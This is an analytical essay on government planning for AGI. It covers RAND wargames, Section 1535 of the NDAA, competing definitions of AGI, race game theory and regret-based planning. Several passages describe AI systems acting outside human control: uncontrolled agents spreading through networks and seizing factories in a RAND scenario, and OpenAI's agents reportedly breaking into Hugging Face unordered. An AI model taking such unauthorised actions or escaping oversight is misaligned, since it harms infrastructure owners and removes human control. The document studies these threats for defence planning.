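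A week later in the story, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through the world's networks and begun taking over factories. Players in every session wanted to strike back but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted to know the agents' goals, but the agents never communicated. In two sessions, players discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

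RAND set the scenario in late 2025 or early 2026, and nothing on that scale happened then. But the difficulty of identifying the attacker was realistic. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI did not learn that its own models were responsible until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A government that suspected a foreign power might have retaliated by then.

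The players did agree on some measures that would help no matter who was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable robots and vehicles.

### Viral Uplift

In RAND's exercise "Viral Uplift", a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. RAND ran the exercise ten times with a total of 119 participants. The participants disagreed about whether AI was a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer", and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular dangerous groups.

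These two disputes are connected. If AI mainly helps people who already have laboratories and training, intelligence agencies can watch them because there are few of them. Restricting the models makes more sense if AI turns beginners into weapon makers, since there would be far too many people to watch. Experiments can inform this choice better than role-play can. In Active Site's laboratory trial, nearly all the beginners failed to complete the core tasks with or without AI, which counts against calling mid-2025 models a "game changer" but not necessarily later ones.

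The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful whichever side was right about AI and would also help against a natural epidemic.

### The Canadian government's workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa for a one-day workshop on AI and national security. They included intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The hosts were Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, and a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation.

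Cass-Beggs and da Mota designed the scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* by combining five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. They chose five of the 30 resulting combinations.

None of the five scenarios depicts a world with AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota "roughly defined" AGI as systems that match or exceed people in most or all relevant cognitive abilities, but left it out because they expected that stage to be very brief. They reasoned that once one such system existed, its owner could run many fast copies of it, and superintelligence would follow immediately or soon after. The scenarios therefore jump from AI just short of AGI to AI that may be more capable than all of humanity combined.

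The copying argument alone doesn't justify such a large jump. If experiments, construction or shortages of computing power slowed progress, the stage the workshop skipped could last for years, and defence ministries would have a lot to do during it. The organisers chose extreme scenarios because they thought governments neglected them, which is reasonable for a one-day discussion. But this choice left officials without a scenario for the kind of AI that most policy documents are about.

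In the most advanced scenario without superintelligence, set in 2030, AI agents complete complex tasks that take experts several hours or days, especially in coding and engineering. By November 2026, the best models could already do software tasks that take about a working week. The scenario also has millions of humanoid robots in workplaces, which is still far from the case. A planner who waited for all of the scenario's features to appear together would have missed the early arrival of the most relevant one, the ability to complete long tasks.

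One recommendation from the workshop was to prevent anyone from developing AGI "(appropriately defined)" or superintelligence until a legitimate process had found the risk tolerable. This wording leaves the definition of AGI to be settled later, but a ban depends on its definitions more than almost any other policy does, because inspectors would have to decide which systems were illegal.

### What role-play can show

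A game is a good way to find out what information people would want in a crisis and which plans they lack. It is also fairly good evidence of how much their assumptions matter. RAND's players received the same facts but recommended incompatible policies, so the differences must have come from what they already believed.

A game can't show whether those assumptions are true. If 90 percent of players thought AGI would bring a permanent advantage, that would only measure their opinions. Players of "Robot Insurgency" concluded that America's current defences would be inadequate, but they were facing an attack that RAND's designers had made nearly impossible to stop.

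The four "Robot Insurgency" sessions also had more analysts than officials. RAND's figures add up to 33 analysts and 17 current or former government officials, and one session had only one official. RAND invited many of the officials because their offices dealt with AI or they had shown an interest in it, so they may have taken AGI more seriously than a real cabinet would.

Every participant also played an American, and the designers decided China's actions in advance. The exercise could therefore show how Americans might react to China, but it couldn't show China's reactions to American moves, and much of the danger of an AGI race comes from those reactions.

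### Section 1535 and the missing definition

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI but has not defined the term. The order is in Section 1535 of the annual defence law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which took effect on 18 December 2025. The section derives partly from the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill Senator Mike Rounds introduced that July. His bill would have set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", and it defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks".

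This definition gave the committee something to debate, but it has the usual problem with "most" and another with "potential". A model might have the potential to match people after more training or with better software around it, so someone could claim that today's models already qualify.

Negotiators combined the Senate's proposal with a similar one from the House of Representatives, according to ARI, an advocacy group that says it helped shape both. The final text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee a broader name that omits AGI, and it defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. Four of the committee's six duties still mention AGI, including the duty to assess whether adversaries are pursuing it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*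 (2025) also kept the term in its headline.

Leaving AGI undefined has some advantages. Any definition Congress wrote into law might soon be out of date, and the committee can't put off its work by declaring that AGI has not arrived. It has to prepare for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including a dangerous model that falls well short of AGI. But that standard rises whenever a company releases a better model. The committee also has to report on other countries' pursuit of AGI, and two analysts with different definitions could read the same intelligence and reach opposite conclusions.

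The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which also includes the second-ranking officers of the armed services. It must meet at least every three months and must send Congress a report, with a public version, by 31 January 2027.

It is not clear whether the committee has done anything. The law required the Pentagon to set it up by 1 April 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that it existed or had met. They point out that the Pentagon didn't have to announce either event, so the lack of an announcement proves little. They are more worried that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Its busy members may hand the work to subordinates, who could write an acceptable report without settling any hard questions.

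By February 2026, the Pentagon office that had overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions, GAO finds*).

Some members of Congress want a more exact mandate. In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan proposed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would change the next defence bill. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts in a wide variety of fields, including chemical, biological and nuclear applications, cyber offence, acting autonomously, persuasion, research and self-improvement. It would also require the Pentagon to divide AGI into tiers according to what matters for national security, hold exercises, and write plans for the crises that the exercises reveal.

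Harrigan's version is the most useful to a planner because it replaces general intelligence with a list of dangerous skills. It resembles the companies' capability thresholds and shares one of their weaknesses, since "wide variety" doesn't specify how many of the skills a system needs. A model that beat every expert at hacking but was mediocre at everything else would presumably not count. The tiers could fix this if one of them covered such a model.

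### From a "Manhattan Project" to "Super Intelligence"

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to and acquire AGI. The commission described AGI as at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. That is a much higher standard than the one in Rounds's bill.

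The comparison with the atomic bomb is misleading in one important respect. The Manhattan Project's scientists had a physical theory of the bomb and could tell whether they had succeeded by setting one off. The manager of an AGI project would have no comparable test. An essay in Lawfare also objects to the Manhattan Project's secrecy, and proposes an open, whole-of-society effort modelled on the Apollo programme. Anyone could also check whether Apollo had met its goal of landing astronauts on the Moon.

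SCSP (2025), an American think tank, noted in January 2025 that the United States had no national programme with AGI in its name, but Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon study whether to create a centralised, highly secure project to develop AGI.

The AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 didn't mention AGI. It called for the government to evaluate leading models for specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, which officials can do without defining AGI.

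On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on "Super Intelligence", along with a voluntary accord with AI companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" as the term for all AI, though its legal definition stays the same. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them.

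An ordinary spam filter therefore belongs to the same category as a system that outperforms every human. At the Ottawa workshop, "superintelligence" meant something that people might understand no better than an insect understands a person. Officials who need to discuss that possibility will now need a different term.

| Text | What counts as AGI | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US-China commission, 2024 | AI that equals people in all cognitive domains and beats the best at every task | A national programme to acquire it |
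| Rounds's bill, July 2025 | AI with the potential to match people at most cognitive tasks | An AGI committee in the Pentagon |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Not mentioned | Tests of leading models for specific dangers |
| Section 1535, December 2025 | Not defined | A committee on advanced AI, including AGI |
| Harrigan's amendment, June 2026 | AI that matches experts in a wide variety of fields, many of them dangerous | Tiers of AGI, exercises and response plans |
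| "Super Intelligence" order, September 2026 | One name for all AI | Use of the new term by federal agencies |

All six are compatible as policy, but a Pentagon analyst who had to base a single threat assessment on them would not know what to assess.

### China and the European Union

China has at least two national institutes that openly aim to build AGI, according to SCSP. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence focuses on basic research and training scientists. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence works on safe and controllable AGI and draws heavily on cognitive science and neuroscience. As described, neither institute closely resembles the $200 billion crash programme in "Two Moonshots".

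It is harder to tell what China's leaders believe. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which already existed. The first translation suggests that China had joined a race for AGI, and the second that it was interested in useful products. The experts who met at the Federation of American Scientists thought China put more weight on spreading AI through its industries, which fits the second reading better, though a government could easily pursue both goals.

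American law contains a similar ambiguity. Section 1535 refers to AGI in some places and to "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence" in others without defining either, so a Chinese translator would have to guess whether Congress meant the same thing by both.

European officials have been more willing to give dates. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at a budget conference in 2025 that the EU had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. That year is almost over, but "approach human reasoning" is too vague for anyone to say for certain whether she was right.

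The EU's binding law does not depend on that forecast. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Regulators can check this much more easily than they can check for general intelligence. However, the amount of computation is a poor measure of what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount.

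### Acting on what a rival might believe

A government can join a race for AGI because it thinks its rival expects AGI to bring a lasting advantage, even if it doesn't expect this itself. RAND has built a mathematical model of the race in which each country decides whether to speed up by comparing the benefits it expects from being first with the risks it sees. Each country acts on its own perception of these benefits and risks, and on its idea of how the other perceives them.

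A simple example shows how this works. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

This country prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. Racing alone would give it a temporary lead, but the risk of accidents makes that slightly worse than mutual restraint. Its worst outcome is holding back while its rival races.

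Let p be the probability, in this country's estimation, that the rival will race. The expected values are

holding back = 3 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 3 − 3p

racing = 2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 2 − p

Racing is better when 2 − p is greater than 3 − 3p, or when p is above one half. If both countries have these preferences but each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will race, both will race and get 1, although each would have preferred both holding back and getting 3.

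The threshold depends on how bad it would be to come second. If a country thinks AGI would give the winner permanent dominance, the 0 in the table might become −3. The value of holding back is then 3 − 6p, and racing is better whenever p is above one fifth. A country that believes this will therefore race on much weaker evidence about its rival. This is why first-mover advantage mattered so much to the players of "Two Moonshots". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to achieve AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage.

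Each side can find evidence that the other has already started. A Chinese analyst could point to the commission's "Manhattan Project" and to a January 2026 strategy memo from Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth as writing that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend. The analyst might also see the September order as evidence of a national superintelligence programme. An American analyst could point to the two Beijing institutes and the more alarming translation of the Politburo's statement. This evidence doesn't establish that either government expects AGI soon, but if one of them reacted to it by spending more, the other could take the new spending as proof.

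Something similar happened with missiles. In the late 1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 500 ICBMs within a few years, and the United States sped up its own programmes, including the first Minuteman. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Photographs could correct that mistake because both sides knew what an ICBM looked like, but photographs of data centres would reveal much less about a race for AGI.

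A country can also make the opposite mistake of overlooking a real programme because it assumes its rival isn't interested. Senator Jim Banks seems to have had this in mind when he wrote to Hegseth on 3 March 2026, in a letter his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*. He recalled that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community the year before. He suggested that the steering committee find out how China thinks about AGI and superintelligence, whether its leaders hope to have AI improve itself, and how well the United States could detect secret AI development. He also asked for a briefing within 60 days.

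Banks's questions are better than most of the official texts because they treat China's beliefs as something to investigate. They would be harder to answer than he may have expected, since the committee would first have to decide what it meant by AGI. Officials in Washington also disagree about AGI, and there is no reason to think that everyone in Beijing agrees.

### How the official texts do on the four tests

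Officials have made the least progress on recognizing AGI. No American text now in force would let them check a company's claim to have reached it, which the players of "Two Moonshots" had to do. The September accord may improve their access to evidence. According to Reuters (December 2026), six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, the same day as the steering committee's report. Auditors who can examine unreleased models would help a great deal, but they would still need criteria for identifying AGI.

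The Pentagon may overlook powerful systems even in its own offices. Section 1533 of the same defence law requires it to assess the "major" AI systems it uses, but Basumallik and colleagues note that this covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those used purely for research and testing. The law would require an assessment of a chatbot with 100,000 users but not of a model that helped 30 specialists plan cyberattacks, even though that model could be far more important.

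Harrigan's amendment covers ability most fully, because its list and tiers would require officials to describe what a system can do. It doesn't mention speed, cost or number of copies, so the Pentagon would have to add those when it wrote the tiers.

Officials have many questions about consequences and hardly any estimates of them. Section 1535 orders the committee to find ways to defend against hostile AI, and RAND's players have suggested some. But nobody has shown which of these would work against an opponent who adapts. RAND plans to repeat some scenarios and give players abilities they lacked, such as a quick way to trace an attack. This would show whether players used the abilities well, but engineers would have to find out whether the abilities can be built.

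The official timetable may be most damaging to warning. The Pentagon's framework for assessing AI models is due in June 2027, about a year and a half after the law took effect. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow almost thirtyfold over that period. The Pentagon then has until 1 January 2028, the day after the steering committee expires, to finish assessing its major systems. By then the horizon would have grown more than a hundredfold since the law took effect.

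## How to plan without an agreed model

The Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI has to report to Congress by 31 January 2027, whether or not its members have agreed on what AGI is. Defence planners are used to this kind of uncertainty. They buy ships and aircraft that will serve for decades without knowing whom they will be used against, and their predictions have often been wrong.

### Failed predictions in defence

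Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, reviewed past predictions in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) and concluded that the military should "prepare to be unprepared". He notes that American planners in 1990 did not expect the Soviet Union to break up, China to rise so fast, or American troops to spend a decade in Afghanistan and Iraq. A list of failures proves little by itself, because it leaves out the predictions that came true. Danzig also cites better evidence, a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that counted both. Over 15 years, Tetlock asked 284 experts more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics, and found few signs that they did better than amateurs or simple extrapolation.

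One of Danzig's cases is about armoured vehicles. During the Cold War the Pentagon measured most of its investments against a single scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Officials thought this scenario was so demanding that forces built for it could handle any other war as a "lesser included case". The M-1 Abrams tank was therefore superb at fighting other tanks on the plains of Germany. In Iraq it needed more fuel than the army could easily deliver, and it is too heavy for most bridges in the developing world. Tanks, and especially personnel carriers, were also vulnerable to homemade bombs in the road, which caused 50 to 80 percent of American deaths in Iraq between summer 2005 and spring 2008.

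A better vehicle was available, the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle (MRAP), which sits higher off the ground. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2005 at the latest, but the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for MRAPs. One participant defended the delay by asking who had had "the crystal ball" in 2003. But according to a National Defense University study, the services resisted buying MRAPs because they tipped over more easily and because military leaders didn't want a vehicle that was useful only in a kind of war they hoped would soon end. Meanwhile, soldiers soldered extra armour onto the vehicles they had.

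The Pentagon failed to predict roadside bombs in Iraq, then was slow to respond once they were in use. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen them in 1985, but by 2005 the threat was known. To address both problems, Danzig recommends faster decisions, postponement of any choice that can wait, factories that can switch products, adaptable equipment, shorter service lives, and competing designs. For example, the Army wanted a 40,000-pound MRAP for Iraq, while the Marines wanted one closer to 16,000 pounds that their helicopters could lift. Having both kinds helped when troops in Afghanistan needed something in between.

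Competing designs cost more, and a navy can't replace its aircraft carriers every five years. These remedies work much better for software. A ministry can sign short contracts with several AI suppliers and avoid building any one model into equipment that must last until 2050.

### Dropping AGI as a planning concept

Some analysts think governments should stop using the term AGI. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary also published by the think tank CNAS, praises the White House for leaving AGI out of its AI Action Plan. It calls AGI an "arbitrary term", irrelevant to the questions that should guide policy, and notes that alarm about it brings AI companies more users, data and revenue. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly call AGI a "seductive but misguided" milestone, because the threshold is unclear and nobody can act on it (quoted in Berkman Klein Center,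 2025).

Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* adds that AGI distracts from better-defined goals. It cites a poll in which 77 percent of AI experts preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The poll only weakly supports dropping AGI from security planning, since governments have to plan even for things that most researchers would rather not build. The article's doubts about how far current methods can go look weaker after the mathematical proofs of 2026, but its objection that AGI is poorly defined still stands.

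The best argument for dropping the term is that planners already have a method that doesn't need it. Capability-based planning starts from what an opponent might be able to do and what the defender has to keep working, without specifying who the opponent is. In Danzig's example from biological defence, American detectors sampled the air for a short list of known germs, so an attacker could defeat them by altering a germ. Since any attacker has to make people ill, Danzig suggested testing the blood of police officers and firefighters as they came off shift, which would work even against a germ nobody had seen before. If many of them showed signs of infection, GPS records from their vehicles would show where they had been exposed.

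The operator of a power grid could do the same with AI. If its equipment receives a command that no member of staff gave, an alarm should sound, whether the command came from a foreign army, a teenager with a chatbot or an AI agent that nobody controls. The operator doesn't have to decide whether the intruder counts as AGI.

A general system might bring several capabilities at once, which is a problem if planners treat each one separately. A health ministry's plan for an epidemic may assume that hospital computers work, while a cyber agency's plan assumes that its staff are healthy. Suppose, for illustration, that each emergency has a 5 percent chance of happening in a given year. If the two are independent, both will happen in the same year about once in 400 years. If a single new model makes both possible, they might coincide as often as once in 20 years. Planners therefore have to ask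 what else such a model can do, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that no one knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible, but argues that this uncertainty "does not absolve policymakers" from taking precautions. CNAS also published that commentary, and later a full report on AGI and the superpowers, so its researchers evidently disagree about the term or still find it useful. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* keeps AGI in its name while trying to move the debate beyond definitions.

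How easily a planner can drop the term "AGI" depends on the job. A grid operator or a hospital can do without it. Officials who coordinate the separate plans will find it harder to drop, because they need some word for a system that disrupts several plans at once. They also have to follow what rival governments believe about AGI, whatever term the officials use themselves.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

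In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND (2025) argue that governments should prepare for the worst case. They draw on the experience of three presidents. George W. Bush planned to reduce America's commitments abroad before the attacks of September 11. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions pulled him back in. Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow, and then Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes.

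The case for this approach is strongest for measures that take years, such as building a spare power grid, because a government can't improvise them in a crisis. Preparing too late is also worse than preparing too early. If AI brings a disaster in the early 2030s, a country that did nothing will suffer badly, whereas one that prepared twenty years too soon will at least have trained experts and better monitoring. Cass-Beggs and da Mota likewise urged governments to tackle the most challenging scenarios first.

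But the lesson of the history that Chorev and Predd cite is clear only in hindsight. A planner in 2000 could have listed dozens of worrying trends, each with its own worst case, without knowing that terrorism deserved the money. Calling a case "plausible" also requires some model of what AI could do. Someone who thinks a laboratory system could take over the world within a year will plan for a very different worst case than someone who expects a wave of blackmail against hospitals.

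Sarma and colleagues point out that the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any precaution, because any precaution might prevent some catastrophe. The harm from excessive caution is harder to see, since nobody can count the defensive tools that rules discouraged companies from building.

A more practical objection is that a plan for the worst case may not work in milder ones. Sarma and colleagues write that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. That is sometimes true, but the Pentagon wrongly believed the same about its tanks. A plan to stop a superintelligence by shutting down a few enormous data centres, for example, would do nothing about a gang running a small model on its own computers.

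Fear of the worst case can also make it more likely. Some strategists have proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would also be too unreliable to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. If one government adopted the doctrine anyway, an exaggerated report about a rival's new model could start the conflict that the doctrine was meant to prevent.

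Chorev and Predd are more cautious than their title suggests. They admit that nobody knows what course AI will take, and they want strategies that officials can adapt. On this reading, worst cases are useful for testing a plan, but it is a mistake to build the whole plan around one.

### Measures that work in many futures

Sarma and colleagues recommend actions that do reasonably well whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050, or through methods nobody has invented yet. Their examples include officials with technical expertise, the capacity to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for international coordination. They separate these from measures that depend on when AGI arrives. Strict near-term safety rules make sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is far off. A government can still adopt measures that depend on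 timing, but it should write down the forecast behind them and check it regularly.

The timing should also depend on the danger. Sarma and colleagues want security measures in place before anyone deploys a model, based on what it can do. Economic policy can wait for visible effects on jobs, but only if the government has already set up the necessary retraining and benefit systems, which takes years.

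*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, gives a more detailed list of proposals to help the American government notice new risks, change policy quickly and contain incidents. It suggests preparing a plan now for compulsory testing and information-sharing, in case companies' voluntary arrangements fail. The plan would impose nothing today but could save months of drafting later. The paper also proposes better protection for whistleblowers, joint exercises with companies, and a formal review after each incident.

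Many of these measures would be useful even if AGI never arrived. Brian Jackson of RAND draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways with little slack between them. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. In a 2026 survey of firms that already use AI, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Jackson expects frequent AI accidents that fall well short of catastrophe but together cause large losses, so being able to recover quickly would help a country in almost any future.

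Frelinger and Mueller apply the same thinking to the race between states in a strategy they call "AGI Rideout". The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster however AGI developed. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or to slow it. They took the idea from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as missiles that could survive a first strike, which gave the country that had them less reason to shoot first.

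Resilience could reduce the pressure to race by making it less dangerous to come second. In the earlier invented example of a country deciding whether to race, holding back while the rival raced was worth 0, and racing became the better choice once the rival seemed more than 50 percent likely to race. If resilience raised that 0 to 0.5, the country could hold back until the probability passed 67 percent. This works only if the defences make a real difference. A rival might also mistake new ways of countering its weapons for preparations to attack.

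Strategies like these can sound agreeable because they avoid hard choices. Predd, Baker and colleagues argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) that people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers remain stable enough for people to build a world where they have that control. Hardly anyone would object, but a finance minister couldn't use this principle to choose between two budgets. Any department can also call its favourite project "robust", so planners need ways to test that claim.

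### Testing a plan's assumptions

A quick way to test a plan is to list everything that has to be true for it to work. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that every confident AI policy rests on hidden assumptions. People who put frontier research first assume that breakthroughs will build on each other and be hard to copy. Those who would rather spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. If either group is wrong, it will waste money and perhaps lose America's lead.

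For each assumption, the planner asks what would show that it was failing and what the country could do about it. A plan to protect a power grid might have a list like this one:

| Assumption | Sign that it is failing | Possible hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few companies have highly capable models | Anyone can download a model that is nearly as good | Prepare for many attackers, including amateurs |
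| The operator can repair flaws before attackers use them | Attackers win more often in exercises | Manual controls and spare equipment |
| Somebody ordered the attack and can be deterred | Investigators trace an attack to agents that nobody directed | Agreed ways to cut off AI agents quickly |

The third assumption has already failed once. Nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, so threatening retaliation could not have deterred the agents. A planner who had written the assumption down would have known that week which part of the plan to change.

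Robust decision making, a method associated with RAND, tests plans more thoroughly. Analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails, whereas the usual approach is to predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. A computer runs the plan through thousands or millions of scenarios, varying how fast AI improves, how soon rivals copy it, how long repairs take and other factors. The analysts find out what the failures have in common, change the plan and run it again.

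A plan might turn out to fail whenever repairs take more than six weeks and attackers get a new model four months before defenders do (these figures are invented). Officials could then discuss how to shorten repairs, which is easier than agreeing on a date for AGI.

Danzig reports that RAND's analysts distrusted small sets of scenarios because any choice of three or four is arbitrary. They preferred to include too many futures, even some that seemed implausible. But a computer can vary only the factors somebody has thought of. A Pentagon program in 1985 might have tried a million versions of a Soviet invasion without including roadside bombs in Baghdad. Danzig also notes that scenarios help planners judge strategies, but someone still has to come up with a good one to test.

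### A worked example of regret

The table below gives a small example of this calculation, in which a government can wait, build broad defences such as backups and faster repairs, or start a crash programme that puts most of its effort into preparing for a sudden leap in AI. The losses are illustrative and combine the cost of each option with the harm it fails to prevent.

| Option | Loss if progress is slow | Loss if middling | Loss if fast | Regret in each future | Worst regret |
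|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0, 15, 55 | 55 |
| Broad defences | 10 | 15 | 50 | 10, 0, 5 | 10 |
| Crash programme | 40 | 35 | 45 | 40, 20, 0 | 40 |

Regret measures how much worse an option turns out than the best choice for the same future:

regret = the option's loss − the smallest loss of any option in that future

If progress is fast, the crash programme has the smallest loss, 45. Waiting would lose 100, so its regret is 100 − 45 = 55. Broad defences are the best choice by this measure because their worst regret is only 10.

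In this example, a planner who looked only at the worst loss would choose the crash programme, because its worst loss is 45 units, compared with 50 for broad defences. That choice would reduce the loss by only 5 units if progress was fast, but increase it by 20 if progress was middling and by 30 if it was slow.

Most forecasters could agree on broad defences even if they disagree about dates. With these losses, waiting has a lower expected loss than broad defences only if slow progress is more than 60 percent likely. The crash programme does better than broad defences only if fast progress is more than 80 percent likely.

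But the answer depends heavily on the 50 in the table, the loss that a country with broad defences would suffer if progress was fast. The true figure might be 90 if a very capable AI finds new flaws faster than anyone can repair them. The worst regret of broad defences would then rise to 90 − 45 = 45, and the crash programme would have the smallest worst regret, at 40. The same is true for any loss above 85. At 90, the crash programme also has a lower expected loss than broad defences once the probability of fast progress passes a threshold. That threshold is between 31 and 40 percent, depending on how the remaining probability divides between slow and middling progress.

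The method therefore still requires some model of AGI. Planners no longer need a definition or an exact date, but they do need to know whether ordinary defences would hold against the most capable systems, which is a large part of the disagreement about AGI. Exercises that give attackers and defenders the same AI model could help to show whether 50 or 90 is closer to the truth.

Minimising regret also has a technical flaw, because adding an option can change the ranking of the others even when their losses stay the same. Suppose someone adds a worldwide ban on advanced AI to the table, with losses of 60, 60 and 5. The ban ranks last, with a worst regret of 60. But because it would lose only 5 if progress was fast, it raises the worst regret of broad defences from 10 to 45, while that of the crash programme stays at 40. The crash programme now ranks first. Officials should therefore ask to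 see the whole table and not only the winner.

### Two triggers for changing course

A government that starts with broad defences needs to know when to do more. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make it reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is distant: AI completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

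Whether AI can already complete such projects depends on how often it has to succeed. According to METR's results in November 2026, the best models had a 50 percent success rate on tasks about one working week (40 hours) long. The table shows when AI would reach a given success rate on a two-week project if this task length kept doubling every 3.6 months and the odds of success halved each time a task became twice as long.

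| Success rate on a two-week project | When AI would reach it |
|---|---|
| 33 percent | Already reached |
| 50 percent | About March 2027 |
| 80 percent | About October 2027 |
| 99 percent | Early 2029 |

So two officials could read the same trigger and act more than two years apart. The earlier dates matter more for security, because attackers can tolerate frequent failure. All the dates are based on the assumption that real projects resemble METR's tasks.

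The developer would be the first to know that a model had passed this trigger, followed by any outside testers it let in. Everyone else would have to wait for the release. If a company used a model internally for four months before releasing it, its newest system might by then handle projects twice as long. Testers also have to prepare in advance, because they need to confirm that a project takes a person two weeks before they can use it to test a model.

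The second trigger is harder to observe and may already have happened. "Half of AI research" could mean half of the hours, the tasks or the important decisions. Anthropic's staff guessed that AI made them about 12 times faster. If a job that once took a person 12 hours now takes one hour, AI has taken over at least 11 of those hours, or 92 percent. Staff guesses are poor evidence, but any speedup of more than two times would mean that AI had taken over more than half of the old working time.

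By that measure, at least one company has probably passed 50 percent. If the trigger refers to decisions about what to study, that company probably hasn't passed it, because people still direct the research. AI's share of the work may also overstate its contribution if some of the extra work consists of experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. Krystal Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses the related problem of distinguishing ordinary AI development from AI that improves itself. Until people agree on how to make that distinction, a company could honestly report 30 percent or 90 percent.

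Only the developers can measure this share directly. Sarma and colleagues want them to agree on a standard way to measure it, but expect each company to hesitate because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) suggests that officials regularly interview AI companies' employees and place auditors inside the companies, just as the American nuclear regulator stations resident inspectors at power plants. In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, one generation of AI makes a company's research two to three times faster, and the next makes it about ten times faster just before an emergency begins. Worried employees don't know whom to call. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is uncomfortably close to the first stage of that scenario.

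Neither trigger would work well for a foreign project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than supporters of MAIM admit. Spies might count a rival's chips, but they would find it much harder to learn what share of its research AI was doing. A government that watched only its own companies might therefore get a precise warning about their progress but miss a foreign project that was further ahead.

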